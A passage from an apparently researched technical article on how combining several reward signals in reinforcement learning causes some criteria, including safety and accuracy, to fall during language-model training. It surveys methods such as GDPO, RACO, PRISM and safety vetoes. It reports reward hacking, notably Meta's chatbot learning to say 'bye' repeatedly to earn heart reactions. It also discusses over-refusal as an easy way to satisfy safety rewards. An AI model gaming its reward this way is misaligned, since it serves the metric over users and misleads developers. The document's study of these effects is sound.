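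Cov(rᵢ, s) = wᵢ Var(rᵢ) + the sum of wⱼ Cov(rᵢ, rⱼ) over every other criterion j

The first term is never negative, because a variance can't be negative. A criterion therefore falls only if the other criteria lower it by more than its own weight raises it.

Suppose a generator has two possible answers to a prompt, and three classifiers (violence, sexual content and self-harm) each score an answer 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. One answer fails only the self-harm criterion, so its average score is 2/3. The other passes only that criterion, so its average is 1/3. The generator initially chooses the answer that fails on self-harm with probability 0.2. If η = 3, each training step adds η(2/3 − 1/3) = 1 to the log-odds of that answer, which multiplies its odds by about 2.72.

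| Steps taken | Probability of the answer that fails on self-harm | Self-harm pass rate | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.61 |

A developer watching only the average would see it rise steadily while the self-harm pass rate fell from 80% to 17%. The covariance between the self-harm score and the total is negative from the start. The self-harm score has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and a covariance of −0.16 with each of the other two scores. With equal weights, its covariance with the total is (0.16 − 0.16 − 0.16)/3, or about −0.053. This becomes positive only if self-harm gets more than half of the total weight. Multiplying the three scores or taking the lowest wouldn't help, because both answers fail at least one criterion and get 0, so training would not favor either.

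The law is an approximation for small steps. It predicts a fall of 0.16 in the pass rate after the first step, and the actual fall is 0.20. With η = 0.3, the predicted and actual falls are both about 0.016.

The covariance also depends on what the generator currently produces, so its sign can change during training. If every sampled answer to a prompt gets the same score on a criterion, the covariance is zero, and the law predicts no first-order change for that prompt.

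### The nine methods

Lu and Jiang tested five methods that combine rewards and four that combine gradients.

| Method | Combines | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Rewards | Adds the rewards with fixed weights, equal in this study |
| Dynamic | Rewards | Changes the reward weights during training |
| Lagrangian | Rewards | Raises the weight of a criterion that misses its limit |
| Smooth Tchebycheff | Rewards | Concentrates on the criterion furthest from its target, a smoothed version of the worst-score rule |
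| PAMA | Rewards | Recalculates the weights by solving a small optimization problem, with the aim of improving all criteria |
| MGDA | Gradients | Uses the shortest weighted average of the gradients, which to first order worsens no criterion |
| GradNorm | Gradients | Adjusts the weights so that the gradients have comparable sizes |
| Nash-MTL | Gradients | Maximizes the product of the criteria's improvements, a rule from bargaining theory |
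| FAMO | Gradients | Adjusts the weights so that all criteria improve at similar rates |

The main task was MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, with three pass-or-fail rewards for accuracy, clarity and conciseness. A response is accurate if its final answer is correct. It is clear if it marks the final answer and shows visible steps, such as a numbered list or words like "first" and "then". It is concise if it is shorter than the average of all the responses the model has produced in training so far. This threshold falls as the model writes less.

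They ran the nine methods and one of their own, COVER, on three small models from Alibaba's Qwen family: Qwen2.5-1.5B, an instruction-tuned version of it, and the newer Qwen3-1.7B. They counted a run as interference if one criterion fell from its peak by more than the noise and more than 15% of its range while another improved. Interference occurred in 19 of the 30 runs, and accuracy was always the criterion that fell. Eighteen of the 19 were on the two Qwen2.5 models. On Qwen3-1.7B, only the linear method showed interference. All the others improved all three criteria except PAMA, which failed to learn the task.

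On the two Qwen2.5 models, all nine methods except PAMA lost at least 0.10 from their peak accuracy. MGDA lost the most, 0.42, even though its steps are supposed to worsen no criterion. The instruction-tuned model ended at 0.38 to 0.46 under those eight methods, below its 0.48 before training. The plain Qwen2.5-1.5B started at 0.02, so it still improved a great deal overall.

Accuracy can also fall because reinforcement learning is unstable, so the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on accuracy alone as a control. Its accuracy ended at 0.535, down 0.059 from its peak. With all three rewards under the linear method, accuracy ended at 0.359, down 0.141. Most of the fall therefore came from training on the criteria together. Responses averaged 505 tokens with accuracy alone and 113 with all three rewards. A model trained only for conciseness wrote two-token responses and got nothing right.

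The more elaborate methods sometimes failed at what they were designed to do. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the rewards were constraint following, a "helpfulness" score that counted words up to 150, and conciseness. The Tchebycheff method is meant to protect the worst criterion, but it collapsed to one-token responses with a helpfulness of 0.00 and a conciseness of 1.00. The Lagrangian method scored 0.582 on conciseness, although its limit required at least 0.85. Only the linear method, the dynamic method and COVER kept all three criteria above 0.69, and they were within 0.03 of each other. On this test, the more elaborate methods often did worse than fixed weights.

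### Why the models differed

Lu and Jiang use the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition to explain the differences between models. Under this condition, the gradient of the total stays large whenever the total is far from its maximum, so training can't stall at a poor solution. They derive a constant that measures how strongly the condition holds. The constant is small when the model rarely produces the best response, when even the best response has a low merged score, or when the gradients from different tokens cancel. A model with a small constant may get stuck with responses that satisfy only the easy criteria.

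They note that parts of the constant take too much computation to calculate for modern language models, so this explanation of why Qwen3 did better remains a hypothesis. The condition also applies only to the total, which can reach its maximum while one criterion falls.

Response length is a simpler clue to which models lost accuracy. The Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Ministral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters all lost accuracy as their responses shrank to about 100 tokens. Qwen3-8B improved from 0.31 to 0.80 on MATH-500 while still writing about 650 tokens per response. In the one Qwen3-1.7B run with interference, responses had shrunk to about 210 tokens. The models that lost accuracy may have stopped writing out enough of their working.

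The covariance law predicted declines inconsistently. On IFEval, helpfulness had negative covariance on 42% of training prompts, and it did decline. On MATH-500, accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.36 although its covariance was almost never negative. The law also did not predict a fall in the pass rate on MBPP, a programming test, or a collapse in coverage on XSum, a news-summarization dataset. Coverage measures how much of a reference summary's wording appears in the model's summary.

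The researchers attribute these misses to the law describing only a single update, but that can't be the whole explanation, because steps that each improve accuracy can't add up to a decline. The proof assumes a tiny step that changes the probabilities for each prompt separately. Real steps are larger and change parameters that all prompts share, so an update that helps on the prompts in one batch can hurt on others. A positive covariance measured on training samples is therefore only weak evidence that accuracy will improve overall.

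### COVER: raising a weight when covariance is low

COVER uses the covariance to adjust the weights. For each criterion it keeps a running average c̄ᵢ of the covariance between that criterion's reward and the weight that the training algorithm puts on each output. The developer sets a target cᵢ*, and after every batch

ln wᵢ ← ln wᵢ + κ × max(0, cᵢ* − c̄ᵢ)

where κ controls the speed. A weight rises while its criterion is below target and otherwise stays where it is. It never falls, although its share of the total can.

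On MATH-500, COVER with an accuracy target of 0.40 reduced Qwen2.5-1.5B's drop from peak accuracy from 0.149 under the linear method to 0.101, and raised final accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435. These are averages over three runs, with standard deviations of about 0.04 for final accuracy. Conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859. On MBPP, COVER reduced the drop in the pass rate from 0.141 to 0.090 in a single run, while conciseness fell from 0.864 to 0.720. Lu and Jiang acknowledge that COVER protects one criterion but worsens another.

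COVER's results depend heavily on the covariance target. Covariance for accuracy normally ran between 0.05 and 0.16, and targets in that range gave no benefit. Targets of 0.20 or more were never reached, so the accuracy weight rose at every step, and with a target of 0.40 it ended at 74% of the total. In that setting COVER acted more as a schedule for raising the accuracy weight than as a controller, so a fixed accuracy weight of similar size would be the natural comparison. The paper compares COVER with fixed weights only on IFEval, where COVER scored 0.714 on constraint following and fixed weights set to COVER's averages scored 0.676. The fixed weights scored higher on helpfulness, 0.764 to 0.729.

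COVER didn't prevent the collapse on XSum, where coverage fell by nearly half within ten steps, before the weight had risen much. On Qwen2.5-7B, targets above 0.10 didn't reliably prevent accuracy from collapsing.

### From answer length to harm

The study's only harm classifier was toxic-bert, which detects rude or hateful wording. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety-related prompts, the harmlessness reward was one minus the highest probability from toxic-bert. This reward was already 0.999 before training and stayed there, because polite instructions for a crime pass the classifier. The experiment therefore shows very little about conflicts between harm classifiers.

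COVER raised the harmlessness weight at every step, from a third of the total to about 71%, with no effect on the score. A criterion can have low covariance because other criteria are pulling it down or because nearly every output already passes it. The difficulty with COVER is that it responds to both cases in the same way. A rare harm would look much like the second case, since most sampled outputs don't contain it.

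The law's derivation doesn't depend on what the scores measure, so the calculation with two answers applies to harm classifiers as much as to accuracy and length. How often harm criteria conflict has to be measured, but they may conflict less than accuracy and conciseness do, because a refusal passes every harm classifier. If refusals account for much of the variation among a model's responses, the harm scores will rise and fall together, and helpfulness is the criterion most likely to fall. The Qwen team's experiment with a single guard model, in which refusals rose to 96.6%, fits that pattern. Conflicts between harms are more likely where the model can't refuse, or where avoiding one kind of content tends to introduce another.

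### Which trade-offs a weighted sum can reach

In the earlier example with harm scores of (0.10, 0.90), (0.90, 0.10) and (0.55, 0.55), no weighted sum ranks the balanced output first. But a generator that picks at random between the two lopsided outputs, producing each half the time, gets average scores of (0.50, 0.50). These are lower than the balanced output's scores on both criteria, so the balanced output isn't on the Pareto front for average scores. If any mixture of outputs is allowed, the attainable averages form a convex set, meaning that every point on a line between two attainable points is also attainable. Every point on the Pareto front of a convex set has the best weighted sum for some choice of non-negative weights.

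However, several points may tie. With equal weights, both lopsided outputs and every mixture of them total 0.50, so the weights can't be used to select the half-and-half mixture. A KL penalty breaks the tie by preserving the original ratio between the two outputs' probabilities, which may not give the mixture the developer wanted.

The half-and-half mixture meets a limit of 0.6 on both average scores, even though every output it produces scores 0.90 on one of the harms. Averages over prompts have the same problem. A developer who needs each output to be acceptable would choose the balanced option.

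A real generator can't produce every mixture either, because the same limited set of parameters determines its responses to all prompts. Suppose three parameter settings gave the same average scores as the three outputs, and no setting gave anything in between. The balanced setting would then be on the front, but no weights would select it. Chen and colleagues note that weighted sums can miss points where the front is not convex. According to Lu and Jiang, existing guarantees that a weighted sum can recover the whole front rely on strong assumptions. A developer could train both lopsided generators and pick one at random for each request, but every output would again be bad on one criterion.

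### Changing the direction of the step

Under a weighted sum, each update moves the model's parameters along −g₀, where g₀ = w₁g₁ + … + wₖgₖ and gᵢ is the gradient of the loss for criterion i. If g₀ has a negative dot product with gᵢ, criterion i gets worse.

Chen and colleagues start from an existing method called conflict-averse gradient descent, or CAGrad. It looks for a direction d close to g₀ that gives the least-improved criterion as much improvement as possible:

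maximize the smallest of gᵢ · d, subject to ‖d − g₀‖ ≤ c‖g₀‖

The model then takes a step along −d. The dot product gᵢ · d is the rate at which loss i falls, and the constant c, between 0 and 1, limits how far d can be from the weighted gradient g₀. The solution is g₀ plus a correction of length c‖g₀‖ in the direction of a new weighted average of the gradients, p₁g₁ + … + pₖgₖ.

The researchers found that this correction could move too far toward criteria the user had given little weight. Their method, RACO, therefore caps each pᵢ at the user's weight wᵢ before calculating the direction of the correction. In an invented example, the gradient for helpfulness is (1, 0) and the gradient for harmlessness is (−1.2, 1.6), with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and c = 0.8.

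| Method | Direction | Improvement in helpfulness | Improvement in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | (0.56, 0.32) | 0.56 | −0.16 |
| CAGrad | (0.61, 0.83) | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| RACO | (0.93, 0.68) | 0.93 | −0.04 |

The weighted sum makes harmlessness worse. CAGrad improves both criteria equally, using a correction with p = 0.57 for helpfulness and 0.43 for harmlessness. RACO caps the 0.43 at 0.20, so helpfulness improves more but harmlessness falls slightly. This result is closer to the chosen weights, but a developer who gave harmlessness a weight of 0.2 could not rely on the correction to protect it. The cap has no effect when the correction consists of a single gradient, because RACO then rescales the correction to its full length.

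Chen and colleagues proved that RACO approaches points where no small step would improve every criterion. The gradient of the weighted loss is also zero at those points, and ordinary training on that loss aims for the same kind of point. A neural network's loss can have many such points, so RACO may end at a better one than ordinary training does, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. A second theorem shows that, with two criteria, capping can make each step reduce the weighted loss faster. In the example, capping does this even though harmlessness gets worse. Both proofs assume exact gradients, whereas the experiments estimated gradients from small random batches.

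### RACO on helpfulness and harmlessness

Unlike the study of the nine methods, the RACO study tested harmlessness in a setting where it could change. During training, RACO learns from pairs of responses in which people have marked the more helpful one and the more harmless one, rather than from classifier scores. It has a separate loss for each kind of label, and each loss falls when the model makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other.

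The team trained base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3, each with about 4 billion parameters, on the BeaverTails safety data. They compared RACO with a weighted sum of the same losses and with AMoPO, which also merges losses with weights. They tried five weightings and scored the responses with separate judge models for helpfulness and harmlessness. RACO generally had a better trade-off than the baselines, but at high harmlessness weights it was slightly less harmless and much more helpful.

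GPT-5.1 also compared RACO's responses with each baseline's, under instructions to put harmlessness first. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, RACO won between 53% and 77% of the comparisons. With a weight of 0.5 or 0.2, its win rate fell below 50% in six cases, to as low as 43%, all on the Qwen base model or the instruction-tuned Gemma model. The percentages all match whole numbers out of 166, which suggests about 166 comparisons per figure and a standard error of roughly 4 points, so most of the six are indistinguishable from a tie.

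RACO's advantage was therefore clearest for developers who care mostly about helpfulness and want to lose less safety. For those who put most of the weight on harmlessness, the evidence is mixed, and a plain weighted loss may work just as well.

These results are consistent with the failures of MGDA and the other gradient methods on MATH-500. Lu and Jiang found that the criteria's gradients there rarely pointed in opposing directions, even while accuracy was falling, so a method that corrects opposing gradients had little to correct. But in a summarization dataset that Chen and colleagues also used, the better summary was the longer one in 60% of the pairs, so the quality and conciseness labels conflicted in those pairs. At a weight of 0.8 on quality, RACO improved both quality and conciseness, while the two baselines improved only quality. Measuring the angle between the gradients before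 choosing a method would be an easy check, although it can't rule out interference.

### Combining policies instead of rewards

A policy, in reinforcement learning, is a generator viewed as a set of probabilities over outputs. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, proposed training one policy for each reward and combining them only when the model writes a response. They argue that merged rewards compete within each update and produce a compromise that is mediocre on everything. Their method, PRISM, also trains one "negative" policy on outputs that fail any criterion, and steers away from it. The combined probability of an output is proportional to

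π₁(y)^α₁ × … × πₖ(y)^αₖ / π₋(y)^γ

where πᵢ is the policy for reward i, π₋ is the negative policy, and the developer chooses the exponents, with α₁ + … + αₖ − γ = 1. All the policies share one network, and a short learned prefix tells the network which policy to follow. At each token, PRISM adds up the policies' logits with these weights. This only approximates the formula, which applies to whole responses.

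In theory, combining policies this way gives the same result as combining rewards. Liang and colleagues derive the formula by maximizing a weighted sum of rewards, minus a penalty for failing any criterion and a KL penalty. The earlier example with two answers shows why the conflict remains. The answer that fails on self-harm again starts with a probability of 0.2. If we train a separate policy on each criterion with η = 3, the violence and sexual-content policies raise this to 0.83, and the self-harm policy lowers it to 0.01. Combining the three policies with exponents of 1/3 and no negative policy gives 0.40, exactly the result of one training step on the averaged reward. A penalty for failing any criterion wouldn't separate the two answers, since both fail at least one.

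Any advantage must therefore come from how the policies learn or from the option to change the exponents after training. For helpfulness and safety, the team trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with PRISM and three baselines: a sum of rewards, a product of rewards, and GDPO, which normalizes each reward separately before adding them. Higher scores are better.

| Test prompts | Helpfulness, sum of rewards | Helpfulness, PRISM | Harmlessness, sum of rewards | Harmlessness, PRISM |
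|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 3.03 | 3.17 | 3.49 | 3.65 |
| HH-RLHF | 3.03 | 3.14 | 4.03 | 4.15 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 4.79 | 4.86 | 6.34 | 6.36 |

PRISM was ahead on both criteria in all three tests, but the margins are small and Liang and colleagues report no error bars. They also give no scores for the model before training, so it is unclear whether 0.14 is a large share of the gain from training. The scores seem to come from the same two reward models they used for training, which would favour the method that best exploits those models' mistakes. Multiplying the rewards gave scores within 0.01 of adding them on every measure, so the choice made practically no difference in this experiment.

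The gains were larger on other tasks, though not always as large as reported. On science questions, where the rewards were for correctness and format, a small DeepSeek model scored 62.7 with PRISM and 45.0 with the best baseline. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the reported lead of 8.0 points falls to 2.6 after correcting one of PRISM's averages, which is given as 58.5 although the three figures behind it average 47.6.

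PRISM lets a developer change the balance without retraining, which is its most practical feature. On a test of calling software tools, raising one policy's exponent from 0.25 to 0.55 improved the corresponding measure each time. The method needs more computation, because the network processes every token once for each reward and once more for the negative policy. With three rewards, the most the team tried, running these passes in parallel kept the delay small (2.12 seconds per response instead of 2.01). One policy for each of the 13 categories in OpenAI's moderation service would require 14 passes per token.

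## GDPO: why a larger weight may not buy more of a criterion

Training usually applies one more calculation to the merged reward before updating the generator, and this calculation can weaken or cancel the effect of the weights a developer has chosen. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, the generator writes a group of outputs for each prompt. An output's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Developers with several rewards commonly add them and normalize the total in this way. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, argues that adding first discards information, and instead normalizes each reward before adding.

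### What normalizing the total removes

With rewards r₁, …, rₖ and weights w₁, …, wₖ, the two advantages are

GRPO: (r − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r), where r = w₁r₁ + … + wₖrₖ

GDPO: the sum over all rewards of wᵢ × (rᵢ − mean of rᵢ) / (standard deviation of rᵢ)

GDPO then normalizes the sums again across the whole batch of prompts, so that advantages don't grow with the number of rewards. Without this step, some runs failed to converge.

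Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two yes-or-no rewards and two outputs per prompt.

| Scores of the first output | Scores of the second output | Totals | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 and 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −1.41, 1.41 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 and 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

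Under GRPO, an output that passes both tests when the other passes neither gets the same advantage as one that passes a single extra test. GDPO doubles it, which Liu and colleagues consider the right signal. (The table leaves out the final batch step.)

In the last row, one output passes only the first test and the other passes only the second. Each output's normalized scores cancel, so neither method reinforces one output over the other. With equal weights, GDPO also fails to separate three outputs with scores of (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, although Liu and colleagues say it would. Each output's second score is one minus its first, so its normalized scores again add up to zero.

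*BalCapRL* (2026), a study of training models to caption images, extends the argument to continuous scores. Two outputs with the same weighted total always get the same GRPO advantage, even if their individual scores differ, whereas GDPO usually gives them different advantages. But GDPO also produces ties, because within one group its formula is a weighted sum in which each reward's weight is wᵢ divided by that reward's standard deviation, and outputs with the same sum are treated as equal.

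### The spread of a score acts as a weight

Suppose a classifier returns a probability from 0 to 1 that an output is free of sexual content, and a grader rates freedom from violence on a scale of 0 to 10. The developer gives both a weight of 1.

| Output | Sexual content | Violence | Total | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 6 | 6.9 | −1.12 | −0.31 |
| Second | 0.8 | 7 | 7.8 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
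| Third | 0.1 | 8 | 8.1 | 0.80 | −0.15 |

GRPO gives the third output the highest advantage, although that output almost certainly contains sexual content. The violence ratings have a standard deviation of 1.0 and the sexual-content scores one of 0.44, so violence has about 2.3 times as much influence on the total. If the developer divides the violence ratings by 10, the totals become 1.5, 1.5 and 0.9, and the third output drops from first to last. The GDPO advantages stay the same, because dividing each criterion's scores by their standard deviation removes the units.

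A few months before GDPO, *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proposed the same normalization of each reward, without the batch step. The paper proves that if the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is very large, the correlation between a reward and the GRPO advantage is the reward's standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. Normalizing each reward first makes both correlations 0.71.

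They also trained small language models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability scores varied more. Training a Llama model with GRPO raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, it avoided difficult Japanese words by answering in English. With separate normalization, readability rose slightly to 0.69 and accuracy to 0.66. GPT-4o-mini compared each trained model's translations with the untrained model's. It preferred the trained model's translations 69% of the time with separate normalization and 36% of the time with GRPO.

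Separate normalization makes the scales comparable, but it doesn't remove the conflict between criteria. Liang and colleagues argue that GDPO still weights rewards implicitly, so the rewards' gradients can interfere with each other. In the earlier example with two answers, all three scores have the same spread, so GDPO changes nothing, and the other two criteria together still outweigh self-harm.

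For yes-or-no classifiers, the implicit weight depends on how many outputs in the group pass. If a share q passes, the normalized scores for a pass and a fail differ by 1/√(q(1 − q)). This gap is 2 when half of 16 outputs fail and 4.1 when only one does. GDPO thus penalizes a rare violation more heavily than a common one. That may be appropriate for a grave harm, but a single false alarm from the classifier gets the same penalty.

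### Tool calling, mathematics and code

Liu and colleagues compared GRPO and GDPO on three tasks, none of which used a harm classifier. In tool calling, they rewarded the model for calling the right software tools and following the required format. In mathematics, they rewarded it for answering correctly and staying within 4,000 tokens. In coding, they rewarded it for passing tests, running without errors, and, when every test passed, keeping within the length limit.

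| Task and model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | Correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Over the length limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Over the length limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
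| CodeContests, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Tests passed | 47.3% | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| | Over the length limit | 83.0% | 19.3% | 15.8% |
| | Code with errors | 29.7% | 3.9% | 2.5% |

AIME is a difficult mathematics competition, and CodeContests is a set of programming problems. Across three models and five mathematics benchmarks, GDPO had fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. Its accuracy was higher in ten, lower in four and the same in one. With three rewards on code, GDPO's pass rates were within 0.7 points of GRPO's on all four benchmarks, and it had fewer overlong answers and fewer errors on each. The gains are fairly consistent, though small in places. The tool-calling figures are averages over five runs, while the mathematics and code tables give single values without error bars.

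GDPO's advantage in the tool-calling test may come partly from the different scales of the rewards. The reward for correct calls ranged from −3 to 3 and the reward for format only from 0 to 1, so format probably has less influence on a plain sum. Liu and colleagues did not test GRPO with both rewards on the same scale, which would show how much of the advantage comes from rescaling alone. They did test GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, a change other developers have adopted. The resulting model's accuracy was 29.3%, close to that of ordinary GRPO, but it never produced the correct format.

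### When an easy objective wins at any weight

On AIME, both methods left all three models less accurate than before training. The models first learned to write short answers. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 training steps, while the correctness reward fell. The correctness reward later recovered more under GDPO than under GRPO, where it began to decline again after about 400 steps.

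Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correctness at 1 and trained the 7-billion-parameter model with length weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. With GDPO, the share of overlong answers on AIME fell from 85.6% before training to 0.2%, 1.5%, 0.8% and 3.9%, respectively, so even the lowest weight achieved nearly all of the reduction. Lowering the weight raised accuracy only from 53.1% to 54.7%. They conclude that when one objective is much easier than another, a model may maximize the easy one whatever the weights.

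Part of this follows from the normalization formula. If every sampled answer to a hard problem is wrong, they all get the same correctness reward, and only the length reward differs. GRPO then divides the weighted length reward by its own standard deviation, which cancels the weight, so a weight of 0.25 gives exactly the same advantages as a weight of 1. GDPO keeps the smaller weight within the group, but correctness provides no opposing signal, so the update still favors short wrong answers.

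Safety could be the easy objective for a chatbot because refusing satisfies it. If none of the sampled answers is helpful, only the safety scores would affect the update, and halving their weight might do little to reduce over-refusals. Liu and colleagues' results make this plausible, but they didn't test it.

### Counting a reward only above a threshold

Their remedy is a gate. The easier reward rₖ counts only if the more important reward rₗ reaches a threshold t:

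gated rₖ = rₖ if rₗ ≥ t, and 0 otherwise

In the mathematics task, a short answer earned the length reward only if it was also correct. With equal weights, a correct short answer still scores 2 and a correct long one 1, but a wrong short answer now scores 0 instead of 1. If every answer in the group is wrong, they all score 0, so length has no effect.

| Length weight | Accuracy, no gate | Over the limit, no gate | Accuracy, gated | Over the limit, gated |
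|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 53.1% | 0.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 54.4% | 1.5% | 56.0% | 31.9% |
| 0.50 | 53.8% | 0.8% | 57.7% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 54.7% | 3.9% | 57.7% | 32.8% |

These are the AIME results for the 7-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO. With the gate and equal weights, it became more accurate than it was before training (55.4%), but it also gave more overlong answers. GRPO with the same gate did worse on both measures, with 53.3% accuracy and 29.2% overlong answers.

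Liu and colleagues say the weights behaved more predictably once the gate was in place. That holds for GRPO, where the share of overlong answers on AIME rose steadily from 29.2% to 51.2% as the length weight fell. With GDPO, the share jumped by almost 20 points when the weight fell from 1 to 0.75 and then barely changed, so a developer would still have to find a suitable weight by trial and error.

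Meta had used a related rule to train its chatbot in *Llama 2* (2023). Helpfulness and safety sometimes trade off, which can make it hard for a single reward model to judge both, so the team trained one for each. The safety model's training data was about 90% safety comparisons and 10% helpfulness comparisons. During reinforcement learning, the reward was the safety score if the prompt was marked as risky or the response's safety score fell below a threshold, and the helpfulness score otherwise.

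With this switch, an unsafe response can't raise its reward by being more helpful, because the helpfulness score no longer counts. But helpfulness doesn't count on a risky prompt either, so only the safety model can penalize an over-refusal there. The switch can also rank responses in the wrong order if the two scores aren't comparable. If the threshold is 0.2, an unsafe response to an ordinary prompt can get a reward of 0.19, its safety score, while a safe but useless response gets 0.05, its helpfulness score. A gate that gives every unsafe response a lower reward than any safe one avoids this problem.

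### When task success outbids safety

*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested GDPO with safety as one of its rewards. The researchers trained the language model Qwen3.5-9B to talk with simulated dementia patients who might, for instance, insist they had already taken their medicine. The GDPO version normalized and added five scores: progress on the care task, the caregiver's manner, the patient's state at the end, changes in distress and resistance during the dialogue, and safety. A dialogue was unsafe if, for example, the caregiver agreed to a second dose or threatened an upset patient.

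Song and colleagues object that high enough scores on the other four criteria can outweigh a safety violation. In their hypothetical example, a dialogue that contains a violation but scores the maximum of 8 for task progress could have a higher advantage than a safe dialogue that scores 5. Task progress alone may not be enough for this. If its standard deviation is 2, as in another of their examples, the 3-point lead is worth 1.5 after normalization. The normalized safety scores of a safe and an unsafe dialogue differ by at least 2, and by 3.3 if only one dialogue in a group of ten is unsafe. The unsafe dialogue would therefore need a further lead on the other criteria of more than 0.5 if the safety gap is 2, or more than 1.8 if it is 3.3. This is possible, and it is easiest when violations are common. If all ten dialogues are unsafe, each has a normalized safety score of zero, and training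 favors the one that does best on the other criteria.

Their method, T²-GRPO, takes safety out of the sum:

advantage = the combined performance score if the dialogue is safe, and −16 if it is not

The performance score adds five rankings within the group, each ranging from −1 to 1, so a safe dialogue can't score below −5. No level of task success can lift an unsafe dialogue above a safe one. Unlike the normalized safety score, the penalty also remains when every dialogue in the group is unsafe.

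The researchers tested each model on 200 new scenarios, with ten dialogues per scenario and Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge.

| Training | Dialogues with a violation | Caregiving quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0.47 |
| GRPO | 11.5% | 0.67 |
| GDPO | 7.6% | 0.74 |
| GDPO with the veto | 2.8% | 0.72 |
| T²-GRPO without the veto | 6.8% | 0.82 |
| T²-GRPO | 2.1% | 0.82 |

GDPO had fewer violations than GRPO even though safety remained open to trade, and replacing the safety score with a veto removed most of the rest. On its own, the veto cost a little caregiving quality. It cost none when combined with the other two changes, which were ranking the scores and rewarding each turn of the conversation separately. The study doesn't include GDPO with a larger weight on safety, so it doesn't show whether a soft penalty could have done as well. (The formula printed for GDPO adds the violation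 flag with a plus sign, which would reward violations. The fall to 7.6% suggests that the code subtracts it.)

The exact violation rates are uncertain. Song and colleagues had two other models check 2,000 dialogues from the final T²-GRPO model for violations, and these judges disagreed on 47, or 2.4%, which is more than the reported violation rate. The paper reports a chance-corrected agreement of 0.87 between them. If both figures are right, each judge flagged about 10% of the dialogues, roughly five times as many as Claude Opus 4.7 did. The ranking of the methods may well hold under another judge, but the veto can only remove what the training judge recognizes as a violation. The patients were simulated, and the researchers say the system is not intended for clinical use.

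### Changing one weight in a live chatbot

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tested different reward weights on users of Meta's chatbot. They trained Llama3-70B with three reward models, for helpfulness, safety and "Love", the predicted chance that a user would add a heart to the response. They kept the helpfulness and safety weights at 0.7 and 0.3 and set the Love weight to 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each reward had its own prompts, and the safety reward, for instance, applied only to prompts designed to elicit harmful responses. The rewards therefore conflicted because all the prompts trained the same parameters, rather than because scores for the same response were added together.

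| Love weight | Heart reactions from users | Helpfulness score | Safety score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | lower | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | lower by a similar amount | 2.8% |

The heart reactions come from a live test with at least a million prompts per version. The 28% increase is a rise from about 1,000 to 1,280 per million responses. The helpfulness and safety scores come from the reward models, outside the live test.

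Tripling the Love weight roughly tripled the gain in hearts and quadrupled the loss of helpfulness, but safety fell by about the same amount at both settings. The developers did not change the safety weight, although its share of the total fell from 30% to 27% and then 23%. Safety may have fallen partly because users rarely add hearts to refusals, including correct ones, and the Love model learned to score some valid refusals low. Han and colleagues tried using a safety classifier to remove such examples from its training data, but this helped only slightly, so they relied on the safety reward to counteract the bias.

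The model also learned to exploit the Love score. Users often add a heart when they end a conversation, and in the Love model's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. At the highest weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who hadn't finished. Han and colleagues limited the problem by choosing the lower weight. For future work, they suggest gating the Love reward so that it counts only when the helpfulness score is high.

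## Image generation: safety directions that cancel when averaged

An image generator without a separate filter produces a picture for every prompt, so it can't avoid a conflict between two harms by refusing, as a chatbot can. The clearest evidence of such conflicts comes from guidance, which steers a picture as the model produces it. Guidance combines directions instead of scores, and opposing directions can cancel when averaged.

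### How guidance steers an image

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps, often about 50. At each step, a neural network predicts the noise in the unfinished image, and the model subtracts part of that noise. Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of open models, works on a compressed version of the image called a latent, written z below.

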